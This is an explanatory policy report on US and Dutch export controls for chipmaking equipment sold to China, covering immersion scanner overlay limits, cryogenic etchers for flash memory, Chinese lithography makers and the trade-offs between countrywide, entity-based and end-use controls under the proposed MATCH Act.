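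Double patterning is therefore just enough for the wires of a 7-nanometre-class chip. The chip's fins need quadruple patterning, as do the wires of a 5-nanometre-class chip. In principle, a Chinese fab can reach both generations without EUV. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government bans even simpler chipmaking tools from export to China* describes ASML's NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i as capable of making both. But by mid-2026 SMIC had apparently not reached a viable yield at 5 nanometres, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

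The extra steps are expensive. Walls built on the sides of ridges form long parallel lines, but a circuit also needs breaks in those lines and holes to connect one layer with the next. The fab has to print these separately. According to Lithos Graphien, a handful of critical layers in the first 7-nanometre chips took three or four passes through the scanner, more than anyone had tried before with immersion. Each pass also needs its own coating, developing, etching, cleaning and measuring, and can introduce defects. If a process had 30 extra passes and each ruined 0.5% of the chips, the fab would lose about 14% of its output to those passes.

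Misalignment causes a different kind of loss. Suppose a fab uses two masks to make lines 19 nanometres wide with 19-nanometre gaps between them. If the second mask's lines land 3 nanometres to one side, the gaps alternate between 16 and 22 nanometres. Wires that are too close may short-circuit, and uneven spacing slows some signals. AnandTech reported in *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner* (2018) that a 7-nanometre process could tolerate a total error of 3.5 nanometres on the finished wafer. The scanner's own error must be smaller than that, because heating and etching also distort the wafer slightly between exposures.

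### Why the rules sort scanners by overlay

ASML's immersion scanners all use the same light and lenses of similar aperture, so new models differ from old ones more in overlay than in resolution. ASML cut overlay error from 3 nanometres in the NXT:1950i to 1.4 in the NXT:2000i, according to Bits&Chips, and over the same period raised throughput from 175 to 275 wafers an hour. A regulator who wants to stop multi-patterning but allow simpler work can therefore set a limit on overlay.

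US officials came to this approach after a mistake with the resolution formula. The October 2022 rules restricted scanners that could print 45 nanometres or less, but required exporters to calculate the figure with a k1 of 0.35. Lithos Graphien points out that this gives 50 nanometres for an immersion scanner, so the rule exempted machines that could print 38. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) changed k1 to 0.25. Every immersion scanner with a full-size lens then fell within the resolution limit, and whether one needed a licence depended only on its overlay.

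The regulations use "dedicated chuck overlay", the accuracy with which a scanner places a new pattern on one that the same machine printed earlier. The chuck is the table that carries the wafer through the scanner. Fabs usually send a wafer to whichever scanner in a matched group is free, which nearly doubles the error. For the NXT:2000i, it rises from 1.4 nanometres on a single machine to 2.5 between machines. Press comparisons often mix up the two measures.

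US export controls now divide scanners between two entries by accuracy. BIS (2024) left machines accurate to 1.50 nanometres or better in 3B001 and moved those between 1.50 and 2.4 nanometres to 3B993.

| Single-machine overlay | ASML models | US control entry | Sales to China in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 nm or less | NXT:2000i and later | 3B001 | Dutch licence needed; ASML does not expect to get one |
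| Above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nm | NXT:1970i, NXT:1980i | 3B993.f.1 | Dutch licence needed; decided case by case |
| Above 2.4 nm | NXT:1965Ci and older | Neither | No licence requirement based on the scanner itself |

The middle group matters most in practice. In January 2024 ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors that only "a handful of fabs" would be unable to get the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, according to Export Compliance Daily's *ASML Not Expecting Licenses for Several Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2024). The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that Chinese companies were "aggressively acquiring" machines that the rules barred only particular firms from buying. The MATCH Act would treat all three groups alike.

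### Why critics say the line leaks

A scanner's overlay rating describes its performance under standard conditions, and a fab can do better by spending more time and money. Lithos Graphien describes several ways to do this. The fab can use the same scanner for all of a wafer's critical layers, which avoids the error from switching machines. A breakdown would then hold up production, but he writes that ASML's immersion scanners are available more than 97% of the time and that the company's engineers arrive within hours of a serious fault. The fab can also run the scanner more slowly and measure more alignment marks. If a pattern still lands in the wrong place, workers can strip the resist and print it again with a correction, because nothing is permanent until the etch.

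All of this reduces output. If 30% of exposures have to be redone, the fab needs 30% more scanners to make the same number of wafers. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) cites a price of nearly $90 million for each ASML immersion machine. A company with state money and no access to EUV might pay that price.

Self-aligned processes make the finished chip depend even less on overlay. In the sidewall method, the thickness of a film sets the spacing of the lines, so doubling the lines requires no second alignment. Lithos Graphien notes that such processes use a wide range of equipment, much of it in use for older chips, which makes them hard to police.

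The NXT:1950i and NXT:1980Di can be upgraded to match the restricted NXT:2000i, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers aim to ban export of DUV chipmaking and etching tools*, which covers an early version of the bill. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* mentions reports of grey-market upgrades to older scanners in China, but not their number or quality. In December 2024, BIS tried to prevent such upgrades by placing export controls on equipment that makes DUV scanners more productive, along with related software and technical knowledge. It also controlled measuring machines that feed corrections to a scanner.

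Lithos Graphien expected ASML to respond to the 2023 limits by selling the NXT:1980Di with its overlay deliberately worsened in software, because ASML could then restore the performance if the rules changed. Anyone able to reverse such a setting could defeat a control that depends on it.

**Older models on advanced layers.** An ASML brochure quoted in Wccftech's *ASML Will Now Require Dutch License To Ship Older Chip Machines* advertised the NXT:1980Di for multi-patterning, as "a cost-effective solution for advanced nodes". TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips entirely with immersion scanners. The AI Futures Project identifies the NXT:1980Di as the machine China can still import for this purpose.

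These points make a strong case against selling the middle group freely, but a weaker one for banning every immersion scanner. Lithos Graphien thought the 2.4-nanometre limit would probably stop the Chinese chipmakers concerned from making 7- and 10-nanometre logic if it applied to them. If he is right, much of the leak comes from officials' willingness to license the NXT:1980i to most buyers, and they could reduce it by refusing those licences throughout China. The argument for a wider ban rests on chips that need less accurate alignment. He expected fabs to make 14-nanometre logic, which US rules count as advanced, even with scanners above the limit.

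Flash memory is the clearest example. Its makers add capacity by stacking more layers and do not need to keep shrinking the pattern, so YMTC can use almost any immersion scanner, and an overlay limit does not stop it. Lithos Graphien estimates that limiting resolution instead, by keeping the lens aperture below 1.1, would leave YMTC's chips about 20% behind its rivals' in capacity and force the company to remake all its masks.

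Because ASML can reduce a scanner's aperture in software, a ban that relies on the 45-nanometre test may have a gap. At an aperture of 1.07, the formula gives 45 nanometres. A scanner set to 1.05 would give 46 and might fall outside the April substitute, unless BIS decided that the "maximum numerical aperture" in the regulations depends on the physical lens rather than the software setting. A text that bans immersion scanners by name avoids this problem.

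### The same machines make ordinary chips

The optics support BIS's view that older factories have legitimate uses for the middle group. The finest wires in a typical 28-nanometre chip have a half-pitch of about 45 nanometres, which an immersion scanner can print in one exposure but a dry scanner cannot. Chips of this generation include wireless chips, display drivers and many of the processors in cars. A ban on all immersion scanners would stop Chinese companies from buying the standard machine for making these chips, even if the companies had no plans to make anything more advanced.

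The ban would spare some ordinary chips. Fabs working at 65 nanometres and above can manage with dry scanners, which are not on the fixed lists in the spring texts. A fab could also make some 28-nanometre layers by double patterning on a dry scanner, and Nikon markets its dry machine partly for multi-patterning. In theory, quadruple patterning would reduce that machine's half-pitch from 65 nanometres to 16, but the breaks in the lines and the connecting holes would be too coarse or would need many more exposures. Dry scanners would therefore reduce the ban's damage to ordinary production and, to a lesser extent, its effect on advanced production.

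A capacity estimate shows how much of each kind of chip is at stake:

wafers per month = scanners × wafers per hour × productive hours ÷ immersion passes per wafer

The table applies it to ten scanners making 7-nanometre-class chips.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per hour | 175 | 250 | 275 |
| Productive hours per month | 500 | 600 | 708 |
| Immersion passes per wafer | 50 | 40 | 30 |
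| Wafers per month from ten scanners | 17,500 | 37,500 | 64,900 |

The low speed is that of the NXT:1950i, and it also represents a newer scanner that the fab has slowed down to improve overlay. The middle speed comes from Wccftech's figure of more than 6,000 wafers a day for the NXT:1980i. Nikon advertises 275 wafers an hour for its NSR-S635E immersion scanner, the same as the NXT:2000i. A month has about 730 hours, and 97% availability leaves 708. The two lower figures are assumptions that allow for reprinting, test wafers and waiting time.

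The figures for passes per wafer are also assumptions, because chipmakers seldom publish them. With the middle figures for speed and hours, assuming 30 passes instead of 50 raises the estimated output from 30,000 wafers a month to 50,000. The estimate also counts every wafer that leaves the scanners, regardless of how many working chips it yields, and assumes the fab has enough of all its other machines.

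It is reasonable to assume about ten immersion passes per wafer for 28-nanometre chips. The same ten scanners would then process 150,000 wafers a month, four times as many as in the middle case for advanced chips. If Chinese companies would otherwise use two of the ten for 7-nanometre work and eight for 28-nanometre work, keeping all ten out would prevent the production of 7,500 advanced wafers and 120,000 ordinary ones a month, or 16 ordinary wafers for each advanced one.

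Supporters can accept that ratio and still defend the ban, because a scanner lasts for decades and its owner can move it to more advanced work later. The eight machines in the example could make another 30,000 advanced wafers a month if the company or the government changed its priorities. Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese chipmakers and authorities do not welcome inspections, so a seller has little chance of discovering the change. The argument is strongest for buyers that already make advanced chips or have close ties to companies that do. The risk is smaller for an independent maker of car chips, which would also need advanced etching, deposition and inspection equipment to make advanced chips, but the loss of ordinary production is just as large.

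Another objection is that a complete ban would help ASML's Chinese competitors. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), which appears to be by the same engineer as the 2023 article, opposes the MATCH Act. It argues that advanced fabs are so reluctant to change scanner suppliers that even Nikon cannot get into them, though the engineer considers its immersion machines as good as ASML's. Chinese start-ups face the same barrier as long as ASML may sell some models in China. A complete ban would remove that barrier and give the start-ups customers who can tell them what goes wrong in production.

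The AI Futures Project agrees that an ASML machine is the best economic choice wherever a Chinese fab can get one. But sales of the middle group have not kept Chinese competitors out of the market entirely. China already requires new fabs to buy half of their equipment domestically, and SMIC has a reason to test Chinese scanners because it cannot buy new ASML scanners for advanced work. Continued exports probably slow Chinese toolmakers, but how much depends on how close they already are to a usable machine.

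### What Chinese scanner makers have delivered

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has worked on lithography since 2002. According to the AI Futures Project, SMEE's only lasting sales have been of machines that use 365-nanometre light, mostly for packaging finished chips. The AI Futures Project found no commercial sales of the SSA600, SMEE's dry 193-nanometre scanner for 90-nanometre chips, but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that the scanner was in mass production by May 2025. Neither source found SMEE's planned immersion scanner, the SSA800, in use in a factory.

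A government purchase in December 2025 is a better guide to what SMEE can reliably supply. The company agreed to provide a scanner with a resolution of 110 nanometres for about 110 million yuan ($16 million). The machine uses 248-nanometre light, an older technology than 193-nanometre light. Its overlay, or alignment error, is 15 nanometres, about ten times that of the NXT:2000i.

SMEE gives a more favourable account, claiming that more than 90% of the key components in its newest scanners for wafer production come from China and that the machines are moving into volume production (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 9 November 2026). Local sourcing would protect SMEE from a ban on parts, but it does not show how accurately or quickly the machines print.

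Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up with links to Huawei, has moved faster. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner, which is meant for 28-nanometre chips, and compared the design with ASML's NXT:1950i of 2008. When the trial became public, it was unclear whether SMIC was printing real chips or only checking that the machine could form a pattern, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's largest foundry testing first domestic immersion DUV lithography tool*. Tom's Hardware also reports that Yuliangsheng is understood to have delivered three machines for testing by the end of 2025, though this has not been officially confirmed.

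In July 2026 the effort appeared to enter production. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported on 27 July that a state-backed company had begun making immersion scanners, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. A day later Reuters' *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Two state-owned shareholders founded Aishengna in 2023 with 7 billion yuan ($1 billion), and it has absorbed teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were due to receive the first machines by the end of the year.

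The evidence for Aishengna's role is thin. Reuters identified the company through one unnamed person, who also said that the scanner needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Aishengna has no website and did not comment. Accounts of its deliveries also differ. Reuters had described them as still to come, while DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that the first five machines had already reached customers. Corporate records show that Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address, which does support the connection between them.

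Nobody outside the project has published the scanner's throughput or overlay. Tom's Hardware reports that the scanner can print 28-nanometre-class features in one exposure and reach 7 nanometres with multi-patterning, but resolution is easier to match than throughput or overlay. JP Morgan's analysts told clients that making a handful of machines was different from making machines that work in high-volume production, which depends on overlay, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers. Many important components still come from Japan, and supply delays have held the 2026 total to about five machines.

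On the available evidence, ASML's immersion scanners still pass the act's chokepoint test, because Chinese machines fall short on both quality and volume. Under the Senate's definition, a Chinese scanner is "comparable" only if a chipmaker would choose it over ASML's or be indifferent between the two. A maker of advanced chips would prefer ASML's to a scanner that resembles a 2008 model and still needs testing.

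Chinese production volumes are also too small. ASML delivers about 130 immersion scanners a year worldwide, and the AI Futures Project puts its market share at 98.7%. The project also counts about 180 DUV machines among China's imports from 2021 to 2024, or 45 a year. If all of them were immersion scanners and demand stayed the same, Chinese companies would have to make 34 a year to meet the Senate's 75% threshold. Aishengna's target of 20 for 2027 would be enough only if demand fell to 26 and the machines were good enough to count.

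This result could change while a ban was in force. TrendForce reports that UBS expects high-volume production of Chinese immersion scanners within two to five years. The AI Futures Project's estimates for machines good enough for commercial 7-nanometre production centre on the mid-2030s. A scanner that works well for 28-nanometre chips could arrive much earlier. Chinese makers of ordinary chips would then have a domestic supplier, but ASML's machines would stay on the April substitute's fixed list until the act expired or Congress changed it.

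## Cryogenic etch: why it was put on the list and taken off

Every version of the MATCH Act has included immersion scanners. The House bill introduced on 2 April 2026 and the Senate bill also named cryogenic etchers, but the House substitute later that month left them out. Their removal has a limited effect because the factories with the most use for them remained under a separate ban. Cryogenic etchers are also less closely connected to AI than immersion scanners are.

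### How plasma cuts a hole

An etcher's chamber contains a thin gas, usually a fluorine compound. Radio-frequency power turns the gas into a plasma, a mixture of electrons, charged ions and reactive fragments called radicals. An electric field pulls the ions straight down onto the wafer, while the radicals drift in all directions. Where ions strike, their energy helps the radicals react with the film, and a pump removes the gases this produces. Because the ions come straight down, the hole deepens much faster than it widens.

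The process becomes harder to control as the hole gets deeper. Radicals hit the walls many times on the way down, so few reach the bottom, and the waste gases have to escape through the same narrow opening. Positive charge also builds up at the bottom and repels the ions that arrive later. These effects slow the etching and can stop it in a very deep hole.

Some ions also glance off the edge of the mask and strike the wall just below it, which makes the hole bulge, a defect called bowing. Conventional processes protect the walls with carbon-rich gases that leave a thin polymer coating. If the coating is too thin, the hole bows, and if it is too thick, the hole tapers or clogs.

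### What changes when the wafer is cold

Cooling first makes the reactants stick. A molecule that lands on a surface stays for a time that depends steeply on temperature:

time on the surface = constant × e^(E ÷ kT)

Here E is the energy that holds the molecule to the surface, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. If E is 0.3 electronvolts, an illustrative value for weak attachment, cooling the wafer from 20 °C to −60 °C keeps the molecule on the surface nearly 90 times as long. More reactant is therefore present at the bottom of the hole when an ion hits it.

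The cold also protects the sidewalls. It slows reactions that rely on the wafer's own heat, so reactants on the walls do little damage. Etching continues at the bottom of the hole, where ions supply the energy. The process therefore needs less polymer, which leaves the hole more open and lets more reactant in and more waste out.

Both effects speed up etching, and the rate also depends on the gas. Researchers from Lam Research, the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and the University of Colorado reported in 2024 that a cold process etched about twice as fast with hydrogen fluoride as with separate sources of hydrogen and fluorine. The rate through alternating films of silicon oxide and silicon nitride rose from 310 to 640 nanometres a minute.

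Toolmakers publish fewer details. Lam Research announced the third generation of its cryogenic process in July 2024 and said only that it runs at well below 0 °C. It claimed the process could etch up to 10 micrometres deep, two and a half times as fast as conventional etching. Tokyo Electron, its main competitor, had announced a year earlier that its own cryogenic process could etch 10 micrometres in 33 minutes, or about 300 nanometres a minute.

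### A hole through a flash memory chip

Cryogenic etch is used mainly to make 3D NAND, flash memory that stacks its cells vertically. The fab deposits hundreds of thin films, alternating between two materials, and etches holes through the whole stack. It then lines each hole with films that store charge and carry current. A memory cell forms wherever a hole crosses a layer, so each hole becomes a string of cells.

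AEI, a trade publication, gives the width of Lam's features as a thousandth of a human hair, or roughly 100 nanometres. At the maximum depth of 10 micrometres, that gives:

aspect ratio = depth ÷ width = 10,000 nm ÷ 100 nm = 100:1

Lam's announcement quotes a more cautious figure of more than 50:1, which would fit a wider or shallower hole.

At a depth-to-width ratio of 100:1, tiny errors in wall angle matter. If each wall leaned inwards by 0.1 degrees, a hole 100 nanometres wide at the top would narrow to 65 at the bottom. At just under 0.3 degrees, the walls would meet before the etch reached full depth.

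Lam advertises a "profile deviation" of less than 0.1%. According to a footnote reproduced by StorageNewsletter, this is the difference between the hole's widest and narrowest points, divided by its depth. For a hole 10 micrometres deep, 0.1% is 10 nanometres, which is still impressive but is 10% of the hole's width.

Chipmakers can also avoid very deep holes by building the chip in sections, called decks. They deposit and etch one stack, build another on top, and line up the new holes with the old ones. If each layer and its insulation took up 45 nanometres, a 10-micrometre hole would pass through about 220 layers, and a 400-layer chip would need two decks. A fab with less capable etchers could use three or four decks, but this would add processing steps and chances of misalignment.

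Most flash production did not use cryogenic etching when Lam made its announcement. Chipmakers were using more than 7,500 of Lam's deep-etch chambers to make NAND, and nearly 1,000 of those chambers used the cryogenic process, which Lam had introduced into volume production in 2019. The process's share has probably grown since then. *Scaling to 1,000-Layer 3D NAND in the AI Era* (Counterpoint Research, 2024), which Lam sponsored, projected that chips would go from more than 300 layers that year to more than 1,000 by the end of the decade. In October 2025 the industry association SEMI (2025) gave Lam an award for the technology.

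A fab without cryogenic machines could still make the chips, but because conventional etching is slower, it would have to buy and house many more etchers. Suppose a fab makes 100,000 wafers a month, and each wafer needs two deep etches that take 33 minutes each with cryogenic machines. If each chamber works 600 hours a month, the fab needs about 183 chambers. If conventional etching takes two and a half times as long, it needs about 458.

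### How much it matters for AI and weapons

Lam Research's *The Road to 1,000 Layer 3D NAND* (2024) lists solid-state drives and memory cards among the uses of flash memory. Lam and its analysts are right that AI increases demand for flash, because AI data centres need it to store training data and saved copies of models.

However, storage is much easier to replace than the high-bandwidth memory beside an AI processor. A company limited to 128-layer flash chips would need about 2.3 times as many chips as one with 300-layer chips, assuming each layer held the same amount of data. Its drives would cost more and use more space and power, but its processors could still train the same models. But the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in December 2024 that a processor without fast enough memory cannot work at full capability, and that almost all advanced chips for AI data centres contain high-bandwidth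 memory.

The military case is similar. Dense flash helps armed forces store images and intercepted messages, and it saves space in drones and missiles, but many of these systems can use older chips. A ban on cryogenic etchers would limit China's AI computing less than a ban on the machines used to make high-bandwidth memory.

### Through-silicon vias are a different job

Makers of high-bandwidth memory also etch deep holes, which is one reason for confusion about the bill. These holes, called through-silicon vias, go through the DRAM chips and are filled with copper to connect the stack from top to bottom. The table compares the two kinds of hole. The via's dimensions are typical values, and its etching time is based on the minimum speed in the US control entry.

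| | Flash channel hole | Through-silicon via |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Alternating thin films on the wafer | The silicon wafer itself |
| Depth | Up to about 10 micrometres | About 50 micrometres |
| Width | About 0.1 micrometres | About 5 micrometres |
| Aspect ratio | 50:1 to 100:1 | About 10:1 |
| Time to etch | About half an hour | About 7 minutes |
| Purpose | Holds a string of memory cells | Connects stacked chips |

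Fabs usually cut vias without extreme cold, by switching rapidly between a gas that etches silicon and one that coats the walls. After filling the vias, the fab grinds the wafer thin from the back and uses another etch to expose the ends of the vias. US rules restrict machines for both etches throughout China, and the April substitute keeps them on its fixed list. Dropping cryogenic etch therefore did not remove controls on the etchers that matter most for stacking AI memory.

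Asia Times blurred the distinction by describing both techniques as ways to drill through the silicon wafer and stack layers. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* described cryogenic tools as shaping silicon for advanced transistors and micromechanical devices. Research laboratories have used cryogenic etching on silicon for decades, often at around −110 °C, but Lam's commercial process cuts insulating films for flash memory. The bill's first text named "cryogenic etch equipment", a phrase broad enough to cover both processes.

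### Why the sponsors dropped the named ban

The April substitute came after industry groups warned of a significant fall in exports and disruption to supply chains, according to National Technology News' *US lawmakers narrow scope of China chip curbs bill*. Shortly before the committee vote, Freifeld reported for Reuters that the substitute removed many of the original restrictions, including the countrywide curbs on Lam's and Tokyo Electron's cryogenic machines. The timing suggests that lobbying worked, but does not prove that it was the only reason.

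Trivium China's *Micron backs US bill targeting China memory rivals* (2026) cites a Reuters report of 22 April that the US memory maker Micron had been a driving force behind the bill. Micron competes with YMTC in flash and with CXMT in DRAM. The substitute kept the ban on foreign companies' sales to both rivals but spared toolmakers a ban on sales to every other Chinese customer.

Tom's Hardware gave a different reason for thinking the change meant little: Chinese chipmakers "could not legally get these tools anyway". If that were true, the named ban would have been redundant.

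### Did existing rules already block the sales?

The control entries support only part of that claim. None of the relevant US entries requires a machine to run at very low temperatures, so they cover a cryogenic etcher because of its other features. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the US government had not substantively updated its chip controls since December 2024. The entries from that month therefore still governed these sales when Congress took up the bill.

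Three entries matter most for machines that cut deep holes in a flash chip:

| US entry | What the etcher can do or contains | Licence needed for all of China? |
|---|---|---|
| 3B993.c.1 | Holes deeper than 30:1 and narrower than 100 nm in insulating films; pulsed power; gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds | No |
| 3B993.c.3 | Pulsed power; valves under 500 milliseconds; a wafer chuck with at least 10 separately heated or cooled zones | No |
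| 3B001.c.1.c | Pulsed power; valves under 300 milliseconds; a chuck with at least 20 such zones | Yes |

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the deep-hole etchers in 3B993.c.1, among other tools, out of its countrywide controls. A Chinese fab can therefore buy such a machine from Lam without a licence if the fab makes only older chips, its owner faces no separate restriction, and the machine doesn't also fit a countrywide entry.

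Whether a cryogenic etcher is controlled could depend on the number of zones in its chuck. One with pulsed power, fast valves and a 20-zone chuck already needs a licence for any Chinese buyer, and it would remain on the April substitute's fixed list. Neither the licence requirement nor the list would cover a similar machine with 19 zones. Lam's announcement mentions pulsed plasma but not the number of zones, so outsiders cannot tell from it which entry applies.

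Advanced factories face much stricter controls. YMTC has been on the Entity List since December 2022 and normally cannot get US equipment. The end-use control also requires a licence for any machine that will help a Chinese fab make flash with 128 layers or more. Tom's Hardware instead cited the rules for 14- and 16-nanometre logic, which are less relevant to a machine used mainly for flash. It also acknowledged that Chinese chipmakers could potentially obtain the tools for their older fabs, which contradicts its claim that they could not get them at all.

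US law has a larger gap for Tokyo Electron, because BIS leaves control of exports from Japan to the Japanese government. If a machine fits one of the three etching entries on Japan's list, the company needs a licence to send it to China, but officials may grant one. The Dutch rules hardly matter here, because the Netherlands has no significant maker of these etchers and its 2023 regulation concentrated on lithography and deposition.

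So Tom's Hardware was right about American machines for advanced flash factories, but wrong about older factories and too confident about Japanese machines. The gap at older factories is narrow in practice. At the 45 nanometres per layer assumed earlier, a 96-layer chip would need holes only about 4 micrometres deep, which conventional etchers can make. An older factory that ordered a cryogenic machine would therefore attract suspicion. BIS tells exporters to treat it as a warning sign when such a factory orders equipment designed for advanced chips, and to resolve the concern before they ship.

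A named ban would still have spared officials from having to prove what a buyer intended to make, and it would have prevented a front company from buying the machine for YMTC. But it would also have covered research tools and factories with harmless uses for such machines, and it would have added little to the restrictions on the companies that most worried the sponsors.

### Would cryogenic etchers pass the chokepoint test?

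Under the April substitute, officials could still put the machines back on the list if they found no comparable Chinese product made in high volume. China is stronger in etching than in lithography, so whether such a product exists is less obvious than it is for immersion scanners.

AMEC, a Shanghai company, specialises in plasma etching, including of insulating films. NAURA, a larger state-backed company in Beijing, has traditionally been stronger in etching silicon and metal, and also sells machines for through-silicon vias.

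American officials have underestimated Chinese etching before. After a submission from SEMI, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Foreign Availability Determination* (2015) found "foreign availability" for a broad class of plasma etchers then under US export controls. AMEC was the main Chinese supplier. The standard for foreign availability closely resembles the chokepoint test: buyers must be able to get a product of comparable quality from a non-US source in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective.

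The precedent does not settle the question for newer machines. BIS introduced controls on more advanced etchers in 2023 because the best foreign equipment had improved. AMEC's machines have improved too. In 2025 it told investors that Chinese fabs were using its 60:1 etcher as standard equipment and that a 90:1 machine would soon reach the market.

Those ratios overlap with Lam's figure of more than 50:1, but they don't measure etch speed, the shape of the hole or the number of working chips per wafer, and they don't show that AMEC can match Lam's cold process. Under the Senate's definition, AMEC's tools would be compared with those that advanced chipmakers outside China would choose, and a company such as Micron would have little reason to choose AMEC over Lam.

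As with electrostatic chucks, the result may depend on how broadly officials define the product. Cryogenic etchers would probably pass the test and go on the list if officials treated them as a separate category. If they were grouped with all deep-hole etchers, AMEC's conventional machines would count towards Chinese production, which would weaken the case for a ban. That grouping would also hide the performance difference that makes the cryogenic machines worth controlling.

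The Chinese company YMTC came close to the leading flash makers without a clear supply of these machines. It was making 232-layer flash in 2022, and by early 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights had found a YMTC chip with about 270 working layers, or 294 including those that store no data. SK Hynix, one of the leaders, had started producing a 321-layer chip a few months earlier.

YMTC built its chip in two decks. At 45 nanometres per layer, each deck would be about 6.6 micrometres deep, and a hole 100 nanometres wide would have an aspect ratio of 66:1, only slightly beyond the 60:1 that AMEC advertises. But YMTC had bought many American etchers before the 2022 restrictions, and which company's machines cut the holes cannot be determined from the layer count. Its progress is good evidence that a fab can approach 300 layers despite the controls, but much weaker evidence that Chinese etchers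 are as good as Lam's.

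## Choosing the target: a country, named companies or advanced factories

Once officials have chosen which machines to control, they have to decide which buyers to restrict. A rule can depend on what a factory makes, who owns it or which country it is in. The choice matters most when outsiders can't be sure what a buyer plans to do.

Suppose a Chinese company founded six months ago wants to buy an NXT:1980i, an ASML immersion scanner accurate enough for multi-patterning. The company says it will make 28-nanometre chips for cars. A well-known chipmaker produces 7-nanometre chips next door, and the city government's investment company owns most of both businesses. In late 2026 ASML would need a Dutch licence for this sale, and officials would decide the case on its merits. The table shows what would happen if the authorities relied on only one kind of control.

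| | End-use control | Entity-based control | Countrywide ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the seller must find out | What the factory will make, and whether it shares production with its neighbour | Whether the buyer is on the list | The machine's specifications, its destination and whether an exemption applies |
| What officials must find out | Whether the buyer's plans are genuine, if the seller applies for a licence | Which companies to list before they buy | Whether the machine belongs on the banned list |
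| Likely result | Sale allowed if the seller finds no sign of advanced production | Sale allowed | Sale refused |
| Easiest way round the rule | Change production after delivery | Buy through a different company | Buy through a different country |

An end-use control leaves the seller to do most of the work of finding out how a tool will be used, even though the seller stands to earn tens of millions of dollars if the sale goes ahead. The size of the order can offer a clue. On the middle estimates used earlier for immersion lithography, one scanner can process about 15,000 wafers a month for 28-nanometre chips, but only 3,750 for 7-nanometre chips. A factory planning to process 30,000 wafers a month for 28-nanometre chips would need two scanners. If it ordered eight, ASML ought to ask why, because eight scanners could process the same number of wafers for 7-nanometre chips.

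But the company could order only two scanners and still help its neighbour. Wafers travel around a factory in sealed boxes, so workers could bring them over from next door, expose them and send them back. The two scanners could handle 7,500 advanced wafers a month this way without leaving the building. BIS treats connected factories as one facility for this reason, but the owner could connect them after ASML had delivered the machines.

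An entity-based control is easier for the seller, who checks a name against a list. BIS has the harder job, because it needs "specific and articulable facts" to show that a company threatens US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A six-month-old company has hardly any record to examine. The suspended affiliates rule would help only if listed companies owned at least half of the buyer. It would not cover companies merely because they shared an unlisted owner.

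Under a countrywide ban with a policy of denial, officials would not need to judge the new company's intentions. With a presumption of denial, ASML could still try to persuade officials that the car-chip plan was genuine, who would then face the same questions as under an end-use control. A buyer could also give a false destination, such as a factory in Malaysia. That would be difficult with a scanner, because ASML's engineers help to install it, but easier with spare parts.

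### Purchases through related companies

Supporters of a countrywide ban argue that Chinese companies already take advantage of the narrower rules. Their most detailed evidence comes from the October 2025 report of the House Select Committee on the CCP. Over 11 months, the committee collected sales data from Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, which together sell an estimated 80–85% of the world's chipmaking equipment. The data covered the toolmakers' 2022 to 2024 financial years and part of 2025. The committee compared each toolmaker's 30 largest customers in China and also used corporate records and public sources. It assumed that the toolmakers' figures were accurate and did not investigate whether any sale was illegal.

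The five companies earned $38 billion from China in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. China's share of their worldwide revenue rose from about 25% to 39%. Each toolmaker's top 30 Chinese customers included five chipmakers that the US government had restricted by the time of the report: SMIC's Beijing business, YMTC, SwaySure, PST and SiEn. From 2022 to 2024, four of the toolmakers together earned 45% of their Chinese revenue from restricted companies.

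The committee's 45% figure counts sales to companies that were on any of three US lists, or had a known affiliate on one, so it does not measure how much equipment got around the rules. Only the Entity List limits exports of equipment, while the others restrict American investment or identify companies that work with the Chinese military. The figure also includes sales made before the government listed the buyer. BIS did not list SwaySure, PST and SiEn until December 2024, so nearly all the sales to them in the data came before then.

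That delay is a better argument for a countrywide ban than the 45% figure. BIS listed PXW, a chipmaker that the committee links to Huawei, in December 2022. PXW belonged to a state-owned investment company in Shenzhen that also owned SwaySure and PST. BIS left these sister companies off the list for two more years, while they became leading customers of all five toolmakers. The affiliates rule alone would not have covered them, because PXW did not own them.

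The committee also found that Lam "may have shifted" some sales from restricted companies to newer substitutes between 2023 and 2024. Huawei has invested in more than 60 Chinese chip companies since 2019 and, according to the committee, directs some factories that appear independent.

These findings show that BIS was slow to identify related buyers, not that a list could never work. The committee itself concluded that restrictions affect the listed companies when officials apply them strictly. BIS did not apply them strictly to SMIC, which it put on the Entity List in 2020 with a permissive licensing policy, and it continued to approve sales. The committee recommended a longer list and automatic coverage of affiliates alongside countrywide bans. It also wanted exporters to sell only to final users, notify BIS of shipments and fit equipment with location tracking.

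### Moving machines and stockpiling

The committee warns that a Chinese company can send a machine to a different factory after buying it. This concern is reasonable, but the warning gives no indication of how often companies do this. Moving a scanner is harder than moving wafers, since engineers have to install and calibrate it again. For neighbouring factories, shared production is probably the greater risk.

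The committee argues that targeted controls allowed China to build up "vast stockpiles" of foreign equipment. The rise in purchases after 2022 fits that account, but the industry was also expanding quickly, and revenue figures don't show whether a machine is in storage or already making chips.

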